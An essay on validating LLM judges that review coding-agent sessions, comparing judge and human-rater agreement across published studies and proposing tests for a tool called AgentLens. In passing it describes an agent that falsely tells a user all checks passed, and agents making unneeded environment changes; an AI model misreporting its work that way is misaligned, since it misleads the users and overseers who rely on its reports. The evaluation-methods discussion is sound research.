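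Raters should check whether each event cited in an evaluation happened. A program can do part of this by searching the transcript for any text the evaluation quotes. A person must then decide whether the event supports the criticism. For example, an agent may run a test that it expects to fail, to reproduce a bug before fixing it. An evaluation that quotes this failure as a mistake cites a real event but draws the wrong conclusion.

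Pisupati and colleagues tested judges' critiques on customer-service and data-science coding tasks. Three data scientists marked each critique as "spot on", as locating a real error but explaining it badly, or as something the judge should not have flagged. Only 555 of the 1,131 critiques were spot on. Another 289 located a real error but explained it badly, and would have counted as successes if the raters had checked only the location.

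This method measures *precision*, the share of a judge's criticisms that are correct. It does not measure *recall*, the share of all real faults that the judge found, because the raters read only trajectories in which a judge had flagged something. Pisupati and colleagues limited the reading this way to save work, and could compare recall only between judges. On the coding tasks, one judge wrote 33 spot-on critiques and another wrote 19, so the second must have missed or badly explained at least 14 errors that the first described correctly.

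To measure recall, raters must read the session and list its faults before they see the review. The two lists can be hard to match, because a judge might describe the four malformed edits as one fault while a rater lists the bad format and the ignored error message separately. *iPrefBench* had this problem when its judge and annotators split the same information into different numbers of pieces, and it compared only the totals for that measure. However, completely different lists can have equal totals. A better method is to link every fault to the steps where it occurred and have another person decide which entries match. In the billing example, both precision and recall would be one half.

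### Why approving finished reviews is weaker

A plausible answer influences the person checking it, an effect called anchoring. This is a problem with showing experts the judge's reviews and asking whether they agree, even though that would be much easier. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured anchoring in a preregistered experiment with 410 online workers, who labelled themes in excerpts from community conversations. Some worked unaided, and others saw labels suggested by a model.

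When five people labelled each excerpt without seeing GPT-4's labels, the majority chose about 40% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen. When they could see GPT-4's labels as suggestions, the majority chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on how the interface presented them. GPT-4's measured F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its labels had not changed. The workers were no faster with the suggestions, but they were more confident.

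Agreement between raters doesn't protect against this effect. Full agreement among the five workers rose from 8% to 38% when GPT-4's labels were already highlighted. They had all seen the same suggestions, so they agreed with each other partly because they agreed with GPT-4.

Experts may be harder to sway than online workers, especially when they can check a quotation against a log, but Schroeder and colleagues leave that question open. Asking raters to approve a review also has another weakness, which expertise doesn't remove. The review draws their attention to the faults it lists, and a rater who confirms them all has little reason to search forty tool calls for a fault it omits.

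Model drafts are still useful for producing labels at scale. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, had more than 63,000 steps to annotate. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels with evidence, and two people checked them against the full trajectory and made the final decisions. This is a sensible way to study agents' failures, but the labels would be a biased test of Claude as a judge.

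A validation study can safely show raters the drafts after they have made their own judgements. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of how people and models label text, annotators chose their labels before seeing the model's labels, which later helped to find examples they had overlooked. Raters of AgentLens sessions could likewise submit their scores and lists of faults first, then read the judge's review, check its claims and add anything they had missed. Explyt should calculate agreement only from the scores submitted before raters read the review.

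## What comparisons with human raters have found

In published comparisons, agreement between LLM judges and human raters ranges from near perfect to no better than chance. Much of this variation comes from what the judge had to decide, and three studies give enough detail to show this. In one, the judge had to identify the purpose of each action. In another, it had to decide whether an agent had broken a rule, and in the third, whether finished work met its requirements.

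### The purpose of single actions

The highest agreement comes from *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. To learn how parts of a harness, such as a planning tool, change the way agents work, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 label every step of tens of thousands of sessions. On SWE-bench Verified, it labeled each turn with one of five purposes: finding the bug, reproducing it, fixing it, verifying the fix, or anything else. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, it gave each action one of ten finer labels, such as reading a file or installing a package. It also labeled the stage at which each failed SWE-bench session first went wrong.

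Three annotators split 200 sessions, and each labelled every item in their share. The ranges below run from the annotator who agreed least with the judge to the one who agreed most.

| Label | Items | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of a SWE-bench turn | 10,254 | 92.7% to 99.0% | 0.881 to 0.984 |
| Purpose of a Terminal-Bench action | 5,306 | 79.8% to 97.3% | 0.758 to 0.965 |
| Stage at which a session failed | 50 | 87.5% to 100% | 0.813 to 1.000 |
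| All labels | 15,610 | 88.7% to 98.4% | 0.858 to 0.980 |

Overall agreement was about 94.2%, with an average kappa of 0.929. Based on these two figures, chance alone would produce only about 18% agreement, because the labels are spread over many categories. The high agreement therefore can't be explained by one label being very common.

The prompts make the task easier because they include rules for borderline cases, which leave the judge little to decide. If a turn both edits the source code and runs a test, it counts as a fix. If a command changes directory and then runs the agent's script, it counts as running the script.

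On Terminal-Bench, one annotator agreed with the judge on 79.8% of actions and another on 97.3%. If they labelled similar numbers of actions, a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. They may have understood the labels differently, or one may have had harder sessions. It is hard to tell which, because each item had only one annotator. Having the annotators label some of the same sessions would have separated the two explanations.

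The 50 failure diagnoses are the closest thing in this study to a written review, and agreement on them looks just as good. But each annotator had only about 17 of them, and even a perfect score on 17 items is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 84%. Unlike an AgentLens judge, this judge also had a prompt that listed the files the correct fix changes, so it could often tell whether the agent had found the right file by comparing two lists.

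The study therefore gives good support for using a judge like this to count agents' actions, such as the billing agent's retries of an edit. It gives much less evidence that the judge would detect the agent's false report to the user.

### Whether an agent broke a rule

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* asked four yes-or-no questions about each run. Did the agent read all the files it needed and no others? Did it do what the user asked? Did it make unnecessary changes to its environment, such as installing packages? Did it waste resources, for instance by repeating a failing command? Three annotators answered them for 200 randomly chosen runs, and the paper scored three judges against the annotators' majority answers.

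The study describes agreement as strong on every question except instruction following. That description is based on raw agreement, and the kappas in its appendix are much less favourable. The table shows raw agreement, with kappa in brackets.

| Question | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Always giving the raters' more common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files read | 96.5% (0.85) | 85.0% (0.08) | 85.0% (−0.01) | 85.5% |
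| Instruction following | 72.0% (0.37) | 68.5% (−0.12) | 70.5% (−0.03) | 75% or more |
| Environment changes | 92.5% (−0.01) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 74.0% (−0.01) | 99.5% |
| Wasted resources | 93.5% (−0.02) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 48.0% (0.01) | 98.5% |

The last column is not in the study, but it follows from the other figures if they all cover the same 200 runs. On the question about environment changes, Gemini disagreed with the raters on 15 runs, and kappa was −0.01. Kappa would have been at least 0.08 if both had flagged even one of the same runs, so they had no flagged run in common. Given the figures for the other judges as well, the raters must have flagged one run out of 200, and Gemini 14 others. DeepSeek flagged 51 runs, but not the one the raters had flagged. On wasted resources, the raters flagged three runs and Gemini flagged ten different ones.

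Gemini's result on files read is the only one of the twelve in the table that beats a judge that never opens the log. On instruction following, Gemini could partly separate good runs from bad, with a kappa of 0.37, but it disagreed with the raters on 56 runs.

The study attributes the near-zero kappas to the rarity of violations. Rarity does make kappa unstable, and one violation in the sample is too few to measure what share a judge would find, but rarity doesn't explain the 14 false alarms. Gemini also judged the study's main results, including the headline finding that an agent changed its environment unnecessarily in 53% of runs where its task was to execute or test a function. The raters upheld none of Gemini's flags of this kind, so someone should check that figure by hand before relying on it.

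The judge's prompt may have caused some of the false alarms. Annotators were told not to flag ambiguous cases of wasted resources, whereas the judge's prompt has no such rule and lists "excessive token/compute usage relative to task complexity" as an example of waste. A judge that followed this prompt would flag more runs than the annotators. Repeating the test with the same instructions for both would show how many of the false alarms come from the prompt's wording.

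Log length may also matter, since the disagreements were mostly in runs with exceptionally long logs. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini did well on whether an agent had opened a certain file, and a judge also has to read the whole log to be sure that it never did.

### Whether the work met its requirements

In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) made the most direct early comparison of judges with individual people. They wrote 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total, such as saving a generated image in a named folder at a certain resolution. Three coding agents, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, attempted every task using GPT-4o, which gave 165 runs and 1,095 requirements to check.

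Three experts first checked every run independently, which took about 58 hours in total, or roughly seven minutes per run for each expert. Pairs of experts disagreed on 10% to 30% of requirements. The three experts then spent another 28.5 hours presenting evidence to each other until they agreed on every verdict.

Zhuge and colleagues compared the model judges, each expert's original verdicts, and the majority of the three original verdicts with this consensus. One judge was an ordinary language model. The other, the "agent judge", could map the project's files, find the ones relevant to a requirement and read them before it answered. The researchers tested both judges with and without the record of how the coding agent had worked.

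| Agreement with the consensus | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge, without the record | 84.2% | 65.3% | 60.4% |
| Ordinary judge, with the record | 68.9% | 71.9% | 70.8% |
| Agent judge, without the record | 88.5% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| Agent judge, with the record | 92.1% | 86.6% | 90.2% |
| Average expert | 89.3% | 84.9% | 85.7% |
| Best expert | 92.6% | 91.0% | 89.9% |
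| Majority of the three experts | 95.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% |

Zhuge and colleagues conclude that the agent judge could be more useful than an average individual evaluator. It beat the average expert on all three systems when it had the record, but fell slightly short on two of them without it. It beat the best expert only on OpenHands, and the majority vote was at least 3 points ahead of every judge on every system.

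The comparison favoured the experts in one way, because they reached the consensus by debating from their own verdicts, and the judges' verdicts played no part in it. But an expert who spends seven minutes on a run will miss things, so matching one expert is a modest achievement.

The ordinary judge did much worse than its agreement percentages suggest. Without a record of the session, it passed 11.5% of OpenHands's requirements, while the consensus passed 42.9%. Rejecting every requirement would have given 57.1% agreement, hardly less than the judge's 60.4%. Kappa, calculated from the published pass rates, is 0.11 for the ordinary judge in this case and 0.80 for the agent judge. Across all conditions, kappa ranged from 0.11 to 0.52 for the ordinary judge and from 0.68 to 0.80 for the agent judge.

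Access to the right files accounted for most of the improvement in agreement. On OpenHands, a version of the agent judge that could only answer questions reached 65% agreement. Adding a map of the project raised this to 76%, then the ability to read files raised it to 82%, and the ability to find the relevant files raised it to 90%. More material didn't always help. The ordinary judge's agreement on MetaGPT dropped by 15 points when it also received the record. A memory of its own earlier verdicts also made the agent judge less accurate, because one mistake led to others. The AgentLens pairwise judge runs a similar risk because it relies on earlier reviews.

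These judges and agents are more than two years old, and the projects had only hundreds of lines of code, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The effect of file access is more likely to still hold. An AgentLens judge works from a prepared transcript and summary, so even a stronger model can't recover a detail missing from both.

### Smaller comparisons

Several other teams have checked a judge on tasks further from everyday coding. In *The Collaboration Tax*, two agents each have half the information needed to solve a puzzle and must talk to each other. The judge answers four questions about each conversation, including whether either agent asked the other for a specific fact. Four experts labelled 100 conversations, half of which had ended in failure. The judge's agreement with the expert majority was highest on whether the agents had combined their information before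 answering (kappa 0.725) and lowest on whether the receiving agent had really reworked the answer before accepting it (0.508).

In *ClawTrack*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 score each turn of an agent's work on 320 workplace tasks, some of which involve coding. It scored four qualities, including efficiency and whether the agent verified its results. For each task, the judge had a rubric with about 39 descriptions of typical behaviour, covering each of five levels. Its scores had a correlation of 0.912 with averaged human scores, and a kappa of 0.851.

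*SWE-Recreation* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents by having them use an unfamiliar app and then build a copy of it. GPT-6 Astra operates the copy and grades each function as full, partial, placeholder or broken. Four experts reviewed 20 samples of its assessments and found more than 95% correct. This is weak evidence, because the experts were reviewing grades the model had already given, which can cause the anchoring that Schroeder and colleagues measured. The sample is also tiny. If each of the 20 was a single grade, all of them must have been judged correct, since 19 out of 20 is exactly 95%.

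The table lists these results with those of the larger studies, roughly in order from narrow judgements to broad ones. It also includes Ma and colleagues' check of simulated users.

| Study | What the judge assessed | Raters and items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* | Mostly the purpose of one action or turn | 3 raters, 15,610 labels, one rater for each | 94.2%; kappa 0.929 |
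| Wu and colleagues | The quality of one turn, using a detailed rubric | Averaged human scores | Correlation 0.912; kappa 0.851 |
| *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Gemini | Whether the agent read the files on a list and no others | 3 raters, 200 runs | 96.5%; kappa 0.85 |
| Zhuge and colleagues, agent judge | Whether the work met one requirement | 3 raters, 1,095 requirements | 83.9% to 92.1%; kappa about 0.68 to 0.80 |
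| Xu and colleagues | Whether one function of a rebuilt app works | 4 raters, 20 samples of the judge's own verdicts | More than 95% approved |
| *The Collaboration Tax* | Four features of a whole conversation | 4 raters, 100 conversations | Kappa 0.508 to 0.725 |
| *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Gemini | Whether the agent followed its instructions | 3 raters, 200 runs | 72.0%; kappa 0.37 |
| Ma and colleagues | Whether a simulated user behaved plausibly | 1 rater, 100 sessions | 77%; kappa 0.142 |

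### Does agreement fall as the judgement gets broader?

Kappa falls from 0.929 at the top of the table to 0.142 at the bottom. This suggests that LLM judges label events well but assess whole sessions poorly, though the rows differ in too many other ways to establish this. If it is true, AgentLens's scores would be less reliable, because they depend on assessing whole sessions.

The judges are different models, some much stronger than others. Some studies compared the judge with one person and others with a majority, which is usually steadier. Half the conversations in *The Collaboration Tax* were failures by design, while the raters objected to only 10 of the 100 simulated users, and kappa is sensitive to that difference. People may also find broad judgements harder, so some of the drop may come from the raters.

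Comparisons within one study avoid several of these problems. The best one is in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, where Gemini's kappa was 0.85 on files read and 0.37 on instruction following, with the same runs and the same raters. This fits the pattern in the table, but the difference can't come simply from how much Gemini had to read, because both questions require the whole log. Gemini could check files read against an exact list, whereas for instruction following it had to decide whether the agent's actions, taken together, did what the user wanted.

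Other comparisons don't fit the pattern. In the harness study, agreement on where a session failed was no lower than agreement on single Terminal-Bench actions, although 50 diagnoses are too few to be conclusive. *The Collaboration Tax* asked its judge a very broad question, whether every claim in a conversation had a source, and kappa was 0.707, higher than for the narrower question of whether one agent had reworked an answer. ClawTrack's high agreement is on the quality of a turn, which takes much more judgement than labelling what happened.

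A better explanation may be that agreement depends on how much the instructions leave open. The judges with the best results had tie-breaking rules, a list of files, or descriptions of behaviour at each score. This would also explain some results that don't fit the original pattern. It is still a hypothesis, because narrow questions are usually easier to define precisely, and no study in the table varied narrowness and precision separately.

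Explyt could vary the breadth of the question and the precision of its definitions with its own material. For the billing session, raters and a judge could answer three questions, from narrowest to broadest: whether an edit call failed, whether the agent ignored an error message that explained the failure, and how seriously its mistakes harmed the session. Half of the raters and half of the judge's runs would get precise definitions and cut-offs for each answer, and the rest would get only the questions. If definitions matter most, agreement on the broadest question should rise sharply when the raters and the judge share them.

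Until someone runs such a test, the existing results support some parts of an AgentLens review more than others. Quoting a failed tool call as evidence is similar to the judgements on which models and people agree. Choosing a final score of 0, 0.5 or 1 is less similar, especially for Pitfalls, where the prompt gives no cut-offs.

### Planted faults

A researcher can test part of a judge's work without any raters by inserting one known fault into a good session and giving the judge both versions. In the billing example, the researcher could start with the rival agent's session, in which the agent honestly reported the failed check, and change only the last message so that it says all checks passed. A good judge should criticise the altered version, but not the original, for a false report.

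Over many such pairs, the judge's recall for a kind of fault is the share of planted faults it finds, and how often it reports faults in the originals gives a false-alarm rate. PersEvalBench uses response pairs in a similar way. The method is particularly useful for rare faults. The raters in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* found only one unnecessary environment change in 200 runs, but a researcher could plant a hundred.

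Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, because an edit can leave contradictions elsewhere in the log and a judge may react to those instead of the fault. The original session may also contain real problems that nobody has noticed, so a person still needs to read a sample of the apparent false alarms.

Planting faults also can't determine how many points to deduct for them. Judges can differ widely in severity, as Sunkavalli's did on the school essays. Two judges might both find the false report in the billing session, but one might give the session 0 for Pitfalls and the other 0.5. Planting the fault lets us check that both judges noticed it, but only people can decide which score is closer to right, and they may disagree too.

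## When human raters disagree: what counts as good enough

Explyt defends its judge by citing its small, informal trials and how tiring long sessions are to rate. Podivilov and colleagues publish no figures from the trials and leave a formal study to future work.

As a reason to rely on the judge, the argument has four steps:

1. People make many mistakes on long sessions, so one person's rating is a poor standard.
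2. The judge agrees with people at least as well as they agree with each other.
3. A judge that does this is at least as good a rater as a person.
4. The judge can therefore take a person's place.

Several studies have measured how well people agree about trajectories, which bears on the claim about mistakes. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, a study of judges in software engineering, uses three sets of human ratings to test whether agreement justifies replacing human raters.

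### How well people agree about trajectories

People often disagree about where a session went wrong. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 computer science students looked for the step that caused each failure. Two students who read the same trajectory chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators looked for the critical error in 110 trajectories from SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark. No two annotators chose the same step in 24 of those trajectories.

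Human raters agree much better about whether the agent finished the job. Graduate students who judged this for computer-use agents in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.77 to 0.88, depending on the agent. *Failure as a Process* reports a similar range for coding trajectories, 0.78 to 0.94, on several finer-grained labels. But its annotators started from drafts written by Claude, and seeing the same suggestions can raise agreement.

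Explyt's claim about human mistakes is therefore plausible for a dimension like Pitfalls and weaker for EndResult. Annotators for Pisupati and colleagues needed about 30 minutes for each data-science coding trajectory, so tiredness may contribute, but it may not be the main cause. A failed session can have several reasonable candidates for the decisive mistake, and rested experts might still choose different ones.

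Matching unreliable raters means little. If exhausted raters picked winners at random, they would agree with each other only by chance, and a judge that also picked at random would agree with them just as often.

### A fair human baseline

A human baseline is how closely one human rater agrees with the others, used as the standard for an LLM judge. Researchers often measure the judge against a pooled label, such as the median or majority of several ratings, but measure people against each other, so the two results aren't comparable.

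Suppose four people and a judge each decide whether five sessions contain a serious fault.

| Session | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Rater D | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | **Yes** | No | No | No |
| 4 | **Yes** | No | No | No | No |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** |

Each of the five is the odd one out exactly once, so the judge is no better or worse than any of the people. But the result depends on the comparison:

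| Comparison | Human figure | Judge's figure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Two people agree on 60% of verdicts | The judge agrees with the majority on 80% | −20 points |
| Matched | One person agrees with the majority of the other three on 80% | The judge agrees with the majority on 80% | 0 |
| Pairwise | Two people agree on 60% | The judge agrees with one person on 60% | 0 |

A negative gap favours the judge. The raw comparison gives the judge a 20-point lead because it compares the judge's labels with a majority vote, which removes individual mistakes, but compares each person's labels with those of another person, who also makes mistakes.

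*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* defines the three gaps in the same way, but uses Krippendorff's alpha instead of percentages:

raw gap = α(people with each other) − α(judge with the pooled label)

matched gap = α(each person with the pooled label of the rest) − α(judge with the pooled label)

pairwise gap = average α(two people) − average α(judge and one person)

For the matched gap, the researchers hold out each rater in turn, so the baseline doesn't depend on one unusual rater. The matched gap works best with at least four raters. With three, each held-out rater is compared with the median of only two ratings, which removes little noise. A study of AgentLens with three raters per session should therefore rely more on the pairwise gap.

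Comparing a judge's correlation with the panel average to the correlation between two raters becomes more misleading as the panel grows. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts scored a model's answers. The judge's scores correlated much better with the experts' average than two experts' scores did with each other, and the paper concludes that the judge aligns with expert opinion more consistently than single experts do with one another. But an expert's scores would also correlate better with the average of the other experts than with one other expert's scores. If similar experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.30, a standard formula puts one expert's correlation with the average of the other 15 at about 0.51.

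Podivilov and colleagues don't say whether Explyt's trials compared the judge with individual annotators or with a combined verdict. If the trials used a combined verdict, we would expect "at least as high" from a judge somewhat worse than a typical annotator. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4 with individual raters, so their result doesn't have this problem.

### Three sets of software ratings

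*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* reanalyses ratings from three earlier studies, each time with the judge that the original researchers had found to be best:

- **Code summaries.** Three people rated each of 1,163 short descriptions of Java or Python code for content, conciseness and fluency. The judge was GPT-4-turbo.
- **Commit messages.** Six people rated 400 messages that developers had written to accompany a code change. They scored how well each message described the change ("what") and the reason for it ("why"). The judge was GPT-4.
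- **Readability.** Nine students rated 124 short pieces of Java code. The judge was Mistral Large.

| Ratings | People with each other | One person with the rest | Judge with the pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries: content | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Java summaries: conciseness | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Java summaries: fluency | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Python summaries: content | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
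| Python summaries: conciseness | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Python summaries: fluency | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Commit messages: what | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Commit messages: why | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

In the raw comparison, the judge is ahead of people in two of the nine rows, "why" and readability. With the matched baseline, people are ahead in all nine, though by only 0.03 on "why", and their lead on readability could be due to chance. The pairwise gaps are close to the matched ones and also favour people in every row. Only the readability gap has a confidence interval that includes zero.

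Newer judges didn't change this. The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 with the original prompts, and also tested CodeVisionary and SE-Jury, two methods that combine several agents' ratings. None of the five beat the original judge in more than four of the nine rows. On "why", the three newer models scored 0.60 to 0.64, below GPT-4's 0.75. CodeVisionary matched people on conciseness (0.53 in Java and 0.55 in Python) but scored only 0.02 and 0.09 on fluency. Both multi-agent methods ran on a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, to limit cost, so stronger models might improve them.

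These results show that a stronger model isn't automatically a better substitute for a human rater. But newer models don't necessarily understand code less well. Alpha also falls when a judge is consistently stricter or more lenient than people, and the original researchers had chosen their prompts for older models.

None of the three datasets contains trajectories. Reading a commit message takes far less time than reading a session with forty tool calls, and people may tire less and agree more when rating one. We therefore can't infer from these figures whether AgentLens's judge would be above or below a human baseline. They do show that a judge can look better than people in a raw comparison but not in a fair one.

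### Contested items

An average over a whole dataset also hides where people disagree. *Beyond correlation* (2024) proposed grouping items by how closely people agreed on them and reporting the judge's results for each group. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* follows this approach with three groups. For commit messages, agreement is high if all six raters gave the same score, partial if their scores spanned one point, and low if they spanned two or more.

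Low agreement was rare for code summaries (3% to 12% of items, depending on the language and criterion) and readability (7%), but common for commit messages (45% for "what" and 50% for "why"). For every criterion, raters had low or only partial agreement on more than a third of the items.

Judges often seem to do best on contested items, where people do worst. The five sessions above show how this can happen without any skill on the judge's part. If we keep only the sessions on which the four people disagreed, we drop session 5. The judge then agrees with the majority every time, while a person agrees with the majority of the other three on only 75% of verdicts. This gap arises because we selected sessions on which people had made unusual judgements and dropped the only session on which the judge had made one.

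The researchers call one test for this selection effect the *constant-quality null*. It puts a person in the judge's place. If rater D plays the judge, the contested sessions are 2, 3 and 4, where A, B and C disagree. D agrees with the majority on all three, although D is no better than the other raters. If a human judge gets the same lead as the model, the lead is not evidence that the model is better than people.

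The other test, the *split-panel control*, needs at least six raters. Three of them determine which items are contested, and the other three provide the human baseline and the pooled label, so one rater's unusual score can't affect both the choice of items and the baseline. With six raters, the researchers average over all 20 ways to choose the first group.

On contested code summaries, GPT-4-turbo beat the matched baseline for content by 0.43 in both Java and Python. A person acting as the judge had a similar lead, 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. But when GPT-4-turbo was compared with the same two raters on the same summaries as that person, its lead was only 0.26 in Java and 0.30 in Python.

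For commit messages, the clearest case is "why". On contested messages, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label was 0.63, while people's agreement with each other was only 0.40. Comparing GPT-4 with the held-out person, who reached 0.57, reduced its lead from 0.24 to 0.06, and the split-panel control reduced it to 0.03. Neither of these smaller leads is convincing. GPT-4 still had a small but statistically significant lead of 0.07 in the pairwise comparison, so it may have had a real advantage here, though that comparison did not control for selection.

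Human raters can also look more reliable than they are when cases they disagree on are left out. *TRAJDEBUG* reports a kappa of 0.674 for the critical step, calculated only on the 86 trajectories where at least two of the three annotators agreed. Including the other 24, where all three disagreed, would lower the kappa.

### Human-Ceiling Agreement

Separate results for each group are informative but make it hard to rank many judges. The researchers therefore propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), which is 0 for a random scorer and 1 for a typical human rater. It uses three average distances for each item:

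- *C* is the distance between two people's scores.
- *D* is the distance between the judge's score and a person's.
- *R* is the distance between a random score and a person's, where the random scorer uses each score as often as people do but ignores the item.

Each item has a weight *w* = *R* − *C*, or 0 if that would be negative. Items count most where people agree much more closely than random scores would. The final score is

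HCA = Σ *w*(*R* − *D*) / Σ *w*(*R* − *C*)

The study gives an example with three raters and a scale from 1 to 5, on which people use all five scores equally often across the dataset:

| Human scores | *C* | *R* | *w* | Judge's score | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | Any | Not needed |

HCA = (2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1) / (2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67) = 2.67 / 4.44 = 0.60

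The judge's agreement with the human raters is 60% of the way from what random scoring would achieve to the level of agreement among the humans themselves. The item with scores of 1, 3 and 5 doesn't count because its raters disagreed more than random scores would.

On the real data, GPT-4 scored 0.75 for "what" and 0.87 for "why". Claude Opus 4.8 was best on "what" with 0.79, and a much smaller open model, QwQ-32B, was best on "why" with 0.91. All three newer models scored below zero on the conciseness of Java summaries, meaning their ratings were further from people's ratings than random scores were.

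A score above 1 doesn't mean a judge is better than people. In the second row of the example, the judge is closer to the raters than they are to each other because it chose the middle score. CodeVisionary scored 1.13 on readability, where people agreed so little that the random and human reference points are close together. HCA also gives little or no weight to contested items. For a tool like AgentLens, contested sessions may be the most important ones, since a developer needs less help with a session that everyone would judge the same way.

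### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

A human baseline shows how far a judge is from people, but not how close it needs to be. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test of whether a judge is close enough. The test needs at least three human raters, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

The test leaves out one rater at a time. For each item, it compares how well the judge and the left-out rater match the remaining raters. It then calculates the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the left-out rater, and the share on which that rater did at least as well as the judge. The judge beats the rater if its share is significantly larger than the rater's share minus a margin. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

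The margin reflects that a model is cheaper than a human rater. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, whose time is expensive, and 0.1 for crowd workers. A judge can therefore be a somewhat worse rater than an expert and still pass. With a margin of 0.2, if the person's share is 85%, a judge with a share of 70% could pass with enough data. This standard is reasonable for saving money, but passing it doesn't show that the judge is as good as a person.

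MT-Bench is the source of the claim about human-level agreement, but none of six models passed the test on its expert ratings when they judged without examples. The best model, GPT-4o, beat none of the three experts. This is weaker evidence against the claim than it appears, because each item had only about two expert ratings, so after leaving one out, the test usually compared GPT-4o with just one other rating.

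*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea for projects in which different people rate different items. The test repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the judge's rating and recalculates alpha. The judge passes if the mixed panel's alpha is reliably above a limit, which by default allows a tenth more disagreement than there is among people alone. For example, if three people reach an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40. The mixed panel's disagreement may then rise to 0.44, so its alpha must be reliably above 0.56.

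The test covered 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%), or 95 (47%) with the best prompt for each model. The dataset affected the results more than the model or the prompt did. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on ratings of persuasion. Passing on one kind of material is therefore little reason to expect a model to pass on coding sessions.

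In simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass the test once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2, which the readability ratings barely reach. If Explyt's raters disagree as much as its argument about tired annotators suggests, their ratings can't justify replacing the raters with an LLM.

### The case for a consistent judge

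Someone defending Explyt could reply that these tests depend on the assumption that human ratings are the right target. Even skilled people are inconsistent, as METR found with maintainers. If people overlook faults because they are tired, a judge that reads every line with the same care will disagree with them when it correctly reports those faults. It could then score worse against a held-out human baseline despite being the better rater.

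Consistency is useful in its own right for nightly testing, because a judge's steady bias cancels out when two versions of an assistant are compared. This works only when the change being tested is unrelated to the bias. For example, a judge might always deduct half a point from agents that write short messages. The penalty cancels out if it applies equally to the old and new versions. But if the new version writes longer messages, its score would rise even though users might not notice an improvement.

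Some LLM judges agree with people more closely than people agree with each other. In *Judge's Verdict*, several reached a kappa of about 0.81, against an average of 0.801 between people. According to the study, these judges may be filtering out human mistakes, or they may be following the majority view and missing subtleties that lead people to disagree. Agreement figures alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Calderon and colleagues prove that, under their own test for labels from a fixed list, the ideal judge always predicts the majority vote, whether or not the majority is right.

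In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM judges rated how comprehensive some legal analyses were and agreed with each other more (alpha of 0.41) than three human raters did (0.09). Each judge's correlation with the human average was only 0.16 to 0.33, and the paper concludes that the judges were following a pattern shared by models. That may be true, but the human average was very noisy. With an alpha of 0.09, a rough calculation suggests that even a perfect judge would correlate with it at only about 0.5. The data are too weak to show whether the LLM judges or the human raters were closer to the truth.

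Raters who agree with each other can also be measuring the wrong thing. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with three experts and 0.04 with five crowd workers. The crowd workers weren't answering at random, since one worker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. But their scores depended partly on the source article and hardly at all on which system had written the summary. The experts predicted the crowd's scores no better than the judge did.

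This is only one dataset, and the experts saw each other's first scores before giving their final ones. Still, Narayanan suggests a useful check for any panel, which is whether its scores distinguish between the systems being compared. If raters can't tell Claude Opus 4.7 from the weakest agent on the AgentLens leaderboard, their agreement doesn't make them a good standard.

### Separating consistency from correctness

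To find out whether a judge is right where people are wrong, researchers need correct answers that come from neither. Omar and colleagues had known labels for one set of photographs, on which an average person was 94% accurate. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the replacement test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. On these photographs, where people were very reliable, agreement with people was a good guide to correctness.

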